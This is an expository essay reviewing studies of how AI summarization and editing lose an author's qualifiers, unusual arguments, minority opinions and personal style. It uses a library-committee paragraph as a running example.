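The smooth version of the library paragraph leaves out the emptiest-hour argument, so the committee never hears one of the author's reasons. It keeps the chair's prediction but drops the chair and the "probably". The author wrote that her chair expects weekends to bring in more people and that "he is probably right". The smooth version says that weekend opening "will bring more people into the library", so the author now seems to be vouching for a forecast she had only reported.

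An AI agent can also drop the source or the uncertainty of a claim when it writes notes for its own later use, which Kwon (2026) calls "factwashing" in *FACTWASH*. Kwon found that this happened 55% of the time in notes based on conversational hearsay, but 7% of the time in notes based on business email. Some of a user's drafts are more like the email, so the problem may be much rarer in them than experiments on rumours suggest.

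*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) later tested what helps a qualifier survive. The experiment started with 60 short claims, each written in two formats. One claim is that a patient is allergic to penicillin, which the patient's adult son reported and nobody has checked against the records. The first format puts the source and the certainty on separate lines below the claim, labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. The second puts the same information in brackets after the claim.

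Kwon used a matched design, placing the two versions of a claim in the same position among the same other notes, in sets of eight. The other notes covered routine office matters, such as a meeting moving to 9:45. A model then compressed all eight notes into 25 words (about three per note) or, in a harder condition, 12 words (one and a half per note). Kwon ran each test three times at each budget, which produced 360 results per format for each model.

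Kwon scored the results with a model that saw only the compressed notes and the claim to look for, and wasn't told which format the claim had started in. It recorded whether the notes presented the claim as established fact, with a qualification, or not at all.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, kept the qualifier 30.3% of the time when it had been in a labelled field and 14.4% when it had been an aside. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56.1% and 40.8% of the time, respectively. The advantage was spread across many claims. On Haiku, 37 claims kept their qualifier more often when it had been in a field, 2 kept it more often when it had been an aside, and 21 tied. On Sonnet, the split was 30 to 8, with 22 ties.

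Kwon also separated the claims that lost their qualifier from those that disappeared. The table shows what happened on Haiku with 25 words.

| Outcome | Labelled field | Aside in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claim kept with its qualifier | 44% | 21% |
| Claim kept as bare fact | 11% | 28% |
| Claim dropped | 45% | 52% |

Haiku dropped roughly half the claims in either format. The formats differed more in the claims it kept, where it stated one in five field claims as plain fact, compared with more than half of the asides. Sonnet dropped about the same number of claims in both formats, 129 and 123 out of 360, so its gain came from keeping qualifiers. When the 12-word results are included, about half of Haiku's gain came from dropping fewer claims.

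Removing a claim's qualifier usually harms an author more than removing an argument, because she may then have to defend something she never said. If an argument is missing, her case is weaker but still her own.

### Explicit wording, length and the withdrawn claims

The labelled version was slightly longer than the aside, so Kwon checked whether length alone explained the result. Adding the sentence "Filed with the rest" to the aside made it the longest of the six formats, but the qualifier survived no more often than with the plain aside. On Sonnet, the blind reader found that the padding lowered the survival rate by 10 percentage points, while an automatic word-based check showed a gain of about 6, so Kwon concludes only that extra length didn't help.

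Adding labels improved results by 10 to 13 points on both models. Writing the qualifier as full sentences instead of a clipped phrase added 12.5 points on Haiku but almost nothing on Sonnet, where removing the brackets around it mattered more. Overall, full sentences such as "This came from the patient's son" did about as well as labelled fields, though the estimates are too rough to show that the two are equally good.

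Kwon also lists nine claims withdrawn during the work, three of which had been the paper's main claim at some point. An early test used only ten claims, all about office projects, and seemed to show the effect on some Claude models but not on Sonnet. With 60 claims on more varied subjects, Sonnet showed nearly the same effect as Haiku. Kwon withdrew the explanation that models delete qualifiers because of their subordinate place in the sentence, since the two models responded to different features. A software error had also thrown out some of the clearest cases of a surviving qualifier and inflated an early estimate of the advantage from 4.0 to 9.3 points.

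These corrections are a good reason to distrust any result in this area based on ten examples. They also make the remaining result more credible, especially because Kwon then published a prediction, wrote 60 new claims and ran the test again on Haiku. The qualifier survived 28.6% of the time in fields and 13.1% in asides, almost the same difference as before. But one person wrote all the claims, both models came from Anthropic, and the blind reader was also a Claude model, so shared errors in automatic scoring remain possible.

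Much of this doesn't carry over directly to a user's prose. A request for 40 words leaves the committee member more than a third of her paragraph. That is generous compared with three words per note, and Kwon claims no effect at looser budgets. Her sentences also form one argument, while Kwon's notes were unrelated and synthetic. A label like "CERTAINTY: hedged" would also be out of place in a statement to a library committee.

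The results for sentences and brackets are more relevant. They suggest that "I have visitor counts for only six weeks" is more likely to survive than "(based on six weeks of counts)", although someone would have to test this on real drafts. Before shortening, an assistant could also make its own labelled list of the draft's hedges and limits to check the result against.

An assistant should check for missing qualifiers after the last cut. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore missing qualifiers to notes before another step compressed them. The model repaired eight of ten notes, but none of the final results changed, because it put the qualifiers in brackets and the compression step removed them. Similarly, if a user asks for 80 words and then for 40, a "may" restored in the first version could be cut from the second.

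### Conversational hedges and formal ones

Counting hedges can miss a shift from conversational to formal ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2 7B, a small older model, summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", were much rarer in the summaries. Formal ones, such as "possibility" and "in some cases", were somewhat more common, but this increase was smaller than the drop in conversational hedges. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries didn't simply become more assertive.

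An assistant that changes "maybe" to "there is a possibility that" keeps the author's doubt but loses her voice and makes the sentence longer. The researchers counted words from lists, so their results don't show whether a speaker's doubt about a particular treatment survived. Speech also contains more hesitation than most written drafts, and someone who dictated a paragraph might be glad to lose "kind of".

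Wake and colleagues then had another model label each video as medically sound or misleading. It missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. The summaries made it more likely to label any video as sound, and it correctly identified 8 out of 10 sound videos instead of 4. The missing hedges may have contributed, but the summaries had also lost emotional and personal language, and technical terms had become more prominent, so the study can't show how much the hedges mattered.

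The researchers also had a model copy out the medical sentences word for word instead of summarizing them. This caused no significant change in the rate of hedges. But in the eight videos they checked by hand, the extracts contained only 23% of the relevant sentences.

### When a lost qualifier changes a decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether such losses affect what a reader decides. They used 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the full text or the bullets and estimated whether the company's shares would probably fall, stay roughly level or rise.

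The models' predictions changed 31.5% of the time when they read the bullets instead of the full filing. Their predictions also changed 7.0% of the time when they read the same full filing again, so random variation explains only a small part of the 31.5%.

Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in each filing into headline results, context that affects how to read them, and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% in the bullets. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a prediction, the original prediction returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16 to 19%. Missing context was therefore one cause of the changed predictions, but most did not return to the original.

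In one call, managers at Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a defence programme, was still fluid and that they couldn't yet put a figure on it. GPT-5.4-mini wrote, "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside." DeepSeek wrote that nobody could quantify the opportunity until the programme had a design and a budget. One of the prediction models predicted that the shares would stay level when given either the transcript or DeepSeek's version, but that they would rise when given GPT-5.4-mini's.

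The original instructions may have encouraged this kind of loss because they required exactly one fact per bullet, which makes it easy to separate a figure from its caveat. A revised prompt called for the comparisons and caveats that affect how a reader would interpret each point. With it, the share of predictions that changed fell to 21.2% for the filings, and the summaries were not noticeably longer. For the investor calls, the share fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could be due to chance. The revised prompt also didn't always work, since GPT-5.4-mini had been given it when it wrote its Golden Dome bullet.

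LLMLingua, a program that shortens a text by deleting words that a language model scores as uninformative, had the worst results. It changed the predictions for about half the filings. This is a reason not to shorten a draft by stripping out its small words, a method Emma Laybourn avoided when she abridged novels.

Models made all these predictions, so the study doesn't show how human investors would react. Cutting a report by 96% also goes far beyond what most users want when they ask for a shorter draft. Still, a committee deciding on library hours could make a similar mistake if it read that visitor counts "confirm" the author's case and never learned that the counts covered only six weeks.

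### Which hedges are filler

Many editors would object that much hedging is padding and that cutting it improves a text, and they have a point. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a model to look for hedges in journal articles and found them in nearly every article in most fields. With hedging this common, some of it is probably habit.

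*SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that hedging words had fallen by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This count doesn't show which hedges should be cut. The drop could reflect better editing, less caution or both, and it doesn't prove that AI tools were responsible. The abstracts didn't become more concise in every way, since the stock phrase "extensive experiments across" became more than five times as common, after adjusting for the larger number of abstracts.

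A better test is whether removing the hedge changes what the author would have to defend. An editor can imagine an unfriendly colleague challenging the new sentence at the meeting. If the author would need evidence that she didn't need before, the hedge was part of her claim; otherwise it was filler. The library paragraph contains both kinds of hedge, and a scope limit that an editor can check the same way.

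| Her words | Without the hedge or limit | What she would have to defend |
|---|---|---|
| "I think we should judge a library by its emptiest hour" | "We should judge a library by its emptiest hour" | The same opinion, so "I think" is filler |
| "may matter more to people whose homes are cold" | "matter more to people whose homes are cold" | A fact she says she can't prove |
| "he is probably right" | "he is right" | The chair's forecast, even if it turns out wrong |
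| "visitor counts for only six weeks" | "visitor counts" | Evidence that sounds more complete than it is |

The test is a practical version of Kaliutau's check for strengthened claims. Lee and colleagues similarly sorted facts in company filings by asking whether a reader would interpret the main result differently if a fact were missing. They warned against counting a fact as important context just because it contained a hedge.

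An editor should apply the test to the finished sentence as well as to each word. In "this may perhaps help", an assistant can cut either "may" or "perhaps" without changing the claim, but cutting both changes it.

The test covers only the strength of a claim. If the committee member had written "I'm afraid I still oppose the plan", cutting "I'm afraid" would give her nothing new to defend, but she might have included it to stay on good terms with the chair. An assistant should leave such phrases alone in a light edit, because they are part of her voice and she asked only for corrections. If she asks for a shorter version, the assistant can reasonably cut them early.

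The hedges that pass the test are usually short. Deleting "may", "probably" and "only" would save three of the 71 words the assistant has to cut from the library paragraph.

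## Studies of which arguments and minority views summaries omit

Most of the words the assistant cuts from the library paragraph must come from its claims, reasons and examples. Most research on which arguments models drop is based on summaries of long documents or of many people's opinions. Those sources contain far more material than one paragraph, so applying the results to an author's own draft is an inference, and some results apply much better than others.

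### Conclusions survive better than reasons

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured how much of an argument eight small open models kept when they summarized legal opinions and computer graphics papers. Annotators had already labelled the sentences that make up the argument. In a legal opinion, these state the issue before the court, the court's conclusion or its reasons. In a paper, they state the authors' own claims, claims about earlier work, or data.

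To score a summary, GPT-4o splits each important argument into single facts. A judge model classifies each fact as correctly stated in the summary, misstated or left out. An argument's score is the share of its facts that are stated correctly, and the summary's score is the average over all the important arguments.

For example, the committee member's main reason contains two facts: we should judge a library by its emptiest hour, and we should not judge it by its busiest. The 40-word version that keeps her case includes only the first, so it scores 0.5 for that argument. It scores 1 for "I still oppose the plan", and its average for the two arguments is 0.75.

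The models omitted far more facts than they misstated. For the 100 legal opinions that GPT-4o judged, their summaries omitted 36% to 56% of the facts and misstated 2% to 5%. For the papers, they omitted between a third and a half and misstated less than 1%.

The best model scored 0.68 on those legal opinions, compared with 0.99 for summaries written by people. On the papers the gap was much smaller, 0.80 against 0.84. The prompt specified only a summary of a given length, so the models had to infer that the argument mattered. That is harder in a legal opinion, where the argument makes up under 8% of the text, than in a paper, where it makes up about three quarters.

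These models had at most 14 billion parameters. Stronger models may misstate more content than they omit, as they did in Laban and colleagues' long editing tasks.

The models also drew mostly on the beginning and end of a document. In the legal opinions, they covered the important arguments less well when those arguments came later on average, though the correlation was weak (between −0.14 and −0.37, depending on the model). The papers showed no clear pattern. Position probably doesn't matter in a paragraph of 111 words, but it could in a thesis chapter.

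Elaraby and Litman found that the models covered a court's conclusions better than its issues or reasons, even after allowing for length and position. If shortening works the same way, an assistant would be more likely to keep a writer's "I oppose the plan" than her emptiest-hour test. Without the test, the committee would not know why she opposes the plan.

### What models treat as important

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues had 13 models summarize the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model first drops what it treats as least important. They turned the content into questions, such as which treatment a medical trial tested, and recorded how well each summary still answered them. Separately, 18 experts rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

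Each model's priorities were consistent across repeated summaries, with a correlation of about 0.98. But their correlation with the experts' ratings was at most 0.35. For GPT-4o it was 0.25, compared with 0.22 for picking sentences at random. For example, all three physicians gave the top rating to a trial's significant statistical results, which mostly appeared only in the models' longer summaries.

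The experts often disagreed with each other too. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, so part of the mismatch arises because there is no single right answer. But the author of a draft can say what matters most in it, so the assistant has good reason to ask her, or at least to tell her what it cut.

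Asking a model what it considers important is a poor way to find out what it will keep in a summary. Even for the best model, the importance it assigned to the questions had a correlation of only 0.56 with what it kept. Switching models may not help much, since models from different companies often agreed about as much as models from the same family did. Trienes and colleagues suggest telling the model what to prioritize, though they didn't test this.

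They also found that only 26% of the medical abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries covered these effects fairly consistently when they appeared. So summaries don't always drop rare content first. However, doctors expect to read about adverse effects, so this finding may not apply to the emptiest-hour test, which nobody on the library committee expects.

### Unusual opinions among a thousand

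For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. Models summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. A small model trained on people's ratings then scored how well a summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

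The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. For the self-reported minority, they counted every participant who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

They also looked for outliers by computing an embedding of each opinion, grouping the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic, and picking out the 10% in each group that were most isolated from their neighbours. Because this compares supporters of tariffs only with other supporters, it can find people who hold a common position for an unusual reason. For instance, one participant wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Of these summary studies, this one comes closest to examining idiosyncratic arguments.

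Both kinds of minority opinion scored lower than the rest. For self-reported minorities, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, it was about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions picked at random, it was only 0.001 to 0.002. The researchers repeated the outlier test on ten topics with 300 opinions each and found a small but very consistent gap, which averaged between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models.

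The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many people who felt they were in the minority wrote tentatively, for example that "more data is needed", even when others had said much the same. The researchers suggest that models omit such opinions because they are stated less confidently or clearly. This explanation would fit the loss of hedges in other summaries, but the researchers didn't test it.

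The random comparison doesn't rule out a problem with the scoring model. Its representativeness scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5, and it might give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. To check, the researchers could write summaries that include some of the unusual opinions and see whether those opinions then score as high as the common ones.

Even if the gap is real, it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most of the unusual reasons. At most, it gives us reason to suspect that when an author gives both a common and an unusual reason, an AI assistant editing the text is more likely to cut the unusual one.

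### Speakers who disappear from a debate

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates. They first had to find a way to measure whether a summary represents each speaker, because standard measures compare the summary with the whole debate.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a made-up debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. On one standard similarity measure, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. They therefore had a model extract what the summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the speaker's own words. The accurate paraphrase then scored slightly higher than the swapped version, at 0.56 to 0.50.

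In summaries of the real debates, most models represented people who spoke in the middle less well. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely. The Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order. But position doesn't always matter. In the deliberation study, the two models checked for this pattern on up to 1,000 short opinions did not show it.

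Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't significantly reduce the effect of speaking order. A stepwise method worked better. The model first recorded the issue, position, arguments and proposals in each speech, along with a few quotations, then combined these records into a summary. This suggests that an assistant shortening a long report could list the claims and reasons in each section before cutting anything, and that a general instruction to treat every section equally might have very little effect.

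Cunningham and colleagues also found that Claude's summaries represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The difference came mainly from leaving out more of what the other parties said, and much less from misreporting it. An editor checking only for false statements would miss this kind of bias. The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when working from official English translations, though the translations may have lost something.

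### Merging opinions before writing

A model that summarizes conflicting opinions normally has to work out the group's overall view while writing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separated these steps for film reviews. A model first reduced each review to a list of verdicts on seven aspects, such as "plot: positive" or "pacing: negative". A formula then merged the lists before a model wrote the summary.

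The formula finds the set of verdicts that conflicts least with the reviews taken together. If seven critics like a film's plot and three don't, a positive verdict conflicts with three reviews and a negative one with seven, so the result is positive. If several sets of verdicts tie, the formula averages them, which can produce a mixed verdict.

If the formula simply adds up the disagreements, as in this example, it picks the majority's verdict on each aspect, even though Aghaebe and colleagues present the method as an alternative to majority voting. The method makes the decision explicit and easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that a small minority's view will be included.

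The method mostly helped weak models. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how clearly each summary showed the critics' disagreements. Merging first, rather than having the model combine the reviews itself, raised a small Llama model's rating from 1.2 to 6.4 but lowered GPT-5's from 6.7 to 5.1.

The lists also don't record reasons. The committee member's paragraph would become "weekend plan: negative", which keeps her stance but omits her reasons for it. Anyone adapting the method to single drafts would have to add at least a field for the reason and another for how sure the author is.

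### Proportional shares and guaranteed places

Researchers disagree about what makes a summary of many opinions fair. Suppose 100 people comment on the library plan, 96 in favour and 4 against, and a clerk has to summarize the comments in five sentences.

One answer is to give each side space in proportion to its numbers. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2024) takes this approach and counts a 50–50 summary as unfair if 70% of the input comes from one political side. By this standard, the four dissenters would deserve a fifth of one sentence, which probably means no mention in practice. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar ideal, a list of five statements that each represent 20% of the population.

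A later paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), divides the length of the text instead. In a 100-word summary, the dissenters would get four words, enough for "Four people oppose it" but not for a reason. The paper also argues for proportionality. If 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite, giving both the same space can be "highly misleading", because readers may think the public is evenly split.

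*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) describes a principle of equal representation, under which groups whose contributions are of comparable quality get equal space. This would give the smaller group in the library debate more space, with two and a half sentences for each side.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object to proportionality because members of large groups repeat one another. If most of the 96 supporters make the same two points, a summary that gives them five sentences has to repeat those points. Li and colleagues instead ask whether the average comment from each group is equally likely to be covered by a sentence in the summary.

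Suppose each sentence about the supporters covers half of them, and each sentence about the dissenters covers all four. If a summary has four sentences about the supporters and one about the dissenters, two sentences cover the average supporter and one covers each dissenter. If it has three about the supporters and two about the dissenters, an average of 1.5 sentences cover each supporter and two cover each dissenter, which is as close to equal coverage as five sentences can get.

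| Rule | Sentences for 96 supporters | Sentences for 4 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| A place for each side | 4 | 1 |
| Equal coverage, as in the example | 3 | 2 |
| Equal space for each side | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Stating the numbers settles much of the dispute. If the clerk writes that 96 people support the plan and 4 oppose it, the clerk can give the dissenters a full sentence without misleading anyone about how many there are. Li and colleagues note that models can also use words such as "most" and "a few" to show how common a view is.

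What a summary should keep depends on its purpose. A reader who wants to know how popular the plan is needs little more than the proportions. A committee that wants to know what could go wrong needs each distinct reason, however few people gave it. The US Environmental Protection Agency tells the public that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website includes similar advice for commenters: "The comment process is not a vote".

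For a consultation like the library's, it therefore seems better to guarantee that the summary includes every distinct reason, but this isn't always possible. If the supporters have six reasons and the dissenters have four, five sentences can't cover all ten properly, and the clerk has to judge which matter most.

### Why proportionality doesn't apply to one author's text

Proportionality is a rule for dividing space between people. The committee member's statement has one author, and its readers expect to learn what she thinks. Even if only 4% of residents share her view, giving it all the space doesn't mislead anyone, because she isn't claiming to speak for the other 96%, who can submit their own statements.

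A proportional summary also depends on each comment accurately stating its writer's view. Suppose all 100 residents have an assistant polish their comments before sending them in, and the assistant softens the four objections into requests to "weigh both needs". A summary exactly proportional to the comments the clerk receives would then report unanimous support, and nobody could recover the objections from those comments.

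An assistant also can't decide which claims to keep by how many words the author spends on each. "I still oppose the plan" takes up five of the 111 words in the library paragraph, and the rest makes little sense without it.

The rule matters when an author describes other people's views. If the committee member were writing the minutes and spent most of the page on her own objection, an assistant could reasonably add a note about the imbalance.

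### The missing test of unusual arguments

No study seems to have directly tested whether models drop or replace an author's idiosyncratic arguments more often than common ones. The closest evidence is from *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025), which had models improve short argumentative texts and student essays, including the essays on self-driving cars. Its results partly contradict the worry that models drop or replace such arguments. The main model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, merged between five and six groups of sentences in a typical first draft of the car essays, but deleted a whole sentence in only about one essay in three.

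The number of sentences that gave a reason fell by about five per essay, but this may reflect tighter writing more than lost arguments. The program that counted them labels whole sentences, so it counts two reasons merged into one sentence only once. It is also wrong about a quarter of the time.

Huber and Niklaus read a sample of the texts themselves and found an essay warning that GPS could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs. Llama kept this odd argument in every version without explaining it. They count this as a weakness because a better version would have explained the argument or removed it, though an author who asked only for clearer prose might disagree.

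One surviving argument isn't enough to settle the question, and there are counterexamples. In the edited essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, gpt-5-mini replaced what one student wrote about enjoying driving with technical and legal problems.

A proper test would compare common and unusual reasons in otherwise identical drafts. Researchers could start with short opinion pieces by real authors and ask 100 other people to list reasons for the same position. A reason that 40 of them gave would count as common, and one that nobody or almost nobody gave as unusual. For the library, the common reason might be that pensioners use it on weekday mornings, and the unusual one the emptiest-hour test.

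The researchers would then write two versions of each draft, one with the common reason and one with the unusual reason, in the same place and at about the same length. Other readers would first rate how clear and convincing the reasons are, so the researchers could match them. Without this step, a model that drops weak arguments would seem to be dropping unusual ones.

The models would get three separate requests for each version: correct the grammar, improve the writing, and cut the text to a third of its length. People who hadn't seen the request would then record whether the reason was intact, weaker, missing, or replaced by a different one. Professional editors should do the same tasks, because they may also favour familiar arguments.

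If common reasons survived 80% of the time and unusual ones 60%, the researchers would need roughly 80 drafts in each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers should report replacements separately from omissions, since authors are more likely to overlook a replacement.

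## Measurements of change in an author's style

An assistant could keep every claim and reason in the library paragraph and still make it sound as though someone else wrote it. Researchers look for this loss by counting small features of a text, such as commas and contractions, before and after a model rewrites it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from road-trip oral histories, written recollections, and posts on Reddit and Facebook.

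GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every story under three prompts, which produced 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third only to rewrite it. None of the prompts asked for new content, but they all allowed much more rewording than a request to fix the grammar would.

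### Counting features of style

Van Nuenen measured 13 features, called markers. Some are simple, such as the number of first-person pronouns per 100 words. The library paragraph has seven in 111 words, or about 6 per 100, while the smooth version has only one ("our"). Function words are the small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers rarely think about how often they use them, so their frequency helps tell writers apart. The measure of vocabulary diversity is roughly how many words a writer uses before repeating too many.

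To compare such different counts, researchers convert each change into an effect size:

d = average change ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the numbers in a set typically are from their average. Suppose a group of stories has a standard deviation of 4 commas. If rewriting adds an average of 5 commas per story, the effect size is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table shows six of the markers under the first prompt, averaged over the three models.

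| Marker | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Function words | −8% | −1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |

Words became only 8.5% longer, but average word length differs so little from one story to the next that this counts as a very large effect. The effect sizes aren't all on the same scale. For most markers, van Nuenen divided the change by how much the texts differed from each other, but for contractions, pronouns and emotion words, the divisor was how much the change itself varied between stories. An average over all 13 markers mixes the two scales, so it is more useful for comparing models and prompts than for measuring how much of a writer's voice was lost.

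### The direction of the changes

Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. The rewrites had longer and more varied words, more commas and dashes, and fewer contractions, function words and first-person pronouns. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The average absolute effect size was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

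This 13-out-of-13 agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the markers overlap. Several measure repetition in slightly different ways, so a less repetitive text will score differently on all of them. The models also differed in ways the markers don't capture. For example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to merge sentences, while Claude split them.

The drop in contractions was largest for the oral histories (−1.15), smaller for Reddit posts (−0.53) and smallest for written recollections (−0.11). GPT-5.4 added contractions, on average, to the last two kinds. This looks like normalization towards a common, moderately formal style, which changes very informal texts the most. People would partly want this, since someone who asks a model to improve a transcript of their speech probably expects it to remove a few instances of "gonna".

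Other kinds of editing may change a text's style differently. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open models edit 1,000 texts, including Wikipedia articles, abstracts and Reddit stories, using 31 prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail. Vocabulary diversity rose only slightly, and the share of function words rose, whereas van Nuenen found that it fell. The two studies used different texts, models and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement. The changes van Nuenen found are therefore good evidence about personal stories, but they may not apply to reports or abstracts.

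### One story before and after

GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, but its edits are still easy to see in a post by someone whose relationship had just ended. The author wrote, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying," and the model changed it to, "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The content is the same, but the edited version is stiffer and sounds calmer.

Earlier in the post, the author describes the break-up in one 41-word sentence that has no commas and ends "but I'm absolutely broken". GPT-5.4 divided it into three sentences, the last of which is "Even so, I am absolutely broken." Van Nuenen argues that the breathless original conveys how overwhelmed the author felt. An English teacher would call it a run-on sentence, and the author may just have been typing quickly. Both readings seem reasonable, and only the author could say whether the effect was intended.

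The rewrite also changes some of the reasoning. The author says, "As I've left school, I don't have many friends", which gives leaving school as the reason. The model's version, "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends", could refer only to timing. Elsewhere, the author says that the couple agreed on the phone that they had a recurring problem, and the model adds a "because" that makes this the cause of the break-up.

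### Fewer words such as "because"

Across the whole collection, causal words and phrases such as "because" and "therefore" became less common (d = −0.47). Abstract nouns such as "realization" (d = +0.58) and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (d = +0.49) became more common. Van Nuenen interprets this as a move from explaining events to summing them up, which makes the narrator seem to have understood everything already.

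If models do the same to arguments, they could make an author's reasons harder to follow without deleting any of them. But a rewrite can drop the word "because" and still keep the reason. The library paragraph uses the word twice, and the 40-word version that keeps the committee member's case doesn't use it, yet a reader can still tell that she opposes the plan because of people whose homes are cold. Someone would have to read the rewrites to find out how often the reason disappears along with the word.

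### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

The simplest remedy is to ask for it. The table shows the average effect size for each model under the three prompts.

| Model | "Improve", keep the meaning | "Rewrite" | "Improve", keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

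Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. It generally limited additions more than removals. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, while the losses of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%. The loss of words such as "because" also shrank only slightly (from −0.47 to −0.39).

Contractions are an exception, because the voice prompt brought their average change close to zero. A model prompted to sound like the author can easily keep "can't", but it may not detect how often the author uses "of".

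Claude's results show a risk of vague instructions. Asking it to preserve the author's voice made its changes smaller on average, but also made the rewritten stories more alike. Their spread across 58 features of style shrank by 16%, compared with 9% under the plain prompt. In one story, the author sees that a stranger online has taken the name "disgusting trash" and writes, "I became worried". Under the voice prompt, Claude changed this to "Something inside me shifted." Where the author described messaging the stranger to ask if they were okay, Claude wrote, "So I reached out."

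Claude seems to have taken "voice" as a request for more expressive writing. A more specific instruction, such as "keep my contractions and don't add any imagery", might have worked better. In grammar correction, detailed prompts greatly reduced unnecessary changes, but van Nuenen didn't test a detailed prompt.

### Whether a program can still recognize the writer

Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original. The program compared letter patterns and word length, ignored the content, and picked the most similar of the 300 original stories. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time. With the plain "improve" prompt, the program matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. A second version of the program, based on common words and vocabulary, gave similar results.

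These figures probably exaggerate the loss of individual style. If a model made everyone's words longer by the same amount, the differences between the writers would survive, but the program would wrongly match each rewrite to someone who naturally uses longer words. Subtracting the average change before matching would show how much this affects the results. It would also help to know how often the program could match stories to their writers after a human editor had improved them.

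Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested authorship more directly, using many texts by each writer. They trained a program to recognize the styles of 50 bloggers from earlier posts, then tested it on new ones. It identified the writers of 81.5% of the original posts, but only 15% after a small Qwen model had rewritten the posts to be clear and professional. Rewrites by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash reduced its accuracy almost as much. The program still lost most of its ability to identify the writer when the researchers told the assistant to preserve the author's voice.

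Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect. On a simpler test based on words and letter patterns, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points after a grammar edit and 38.5 after a heavy rewrite. An author who wants to keep their voice therefore seems better off asking for corrections than for a rewrite that preserves it, though Abdulhai and colleagues found that even a grammar edit can change a text's meaning.

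### What the counts leave out

A program can detect differences that no reader would notice, such as a change in how often the committee member writes "of". Her friends would notice if an edit removed the four people by the radiator, but that cut might barely change the program's counts. Neither van Nuenen nor Malik and Awan tested whether people noticed the changes, and both studies list this as a limitation.

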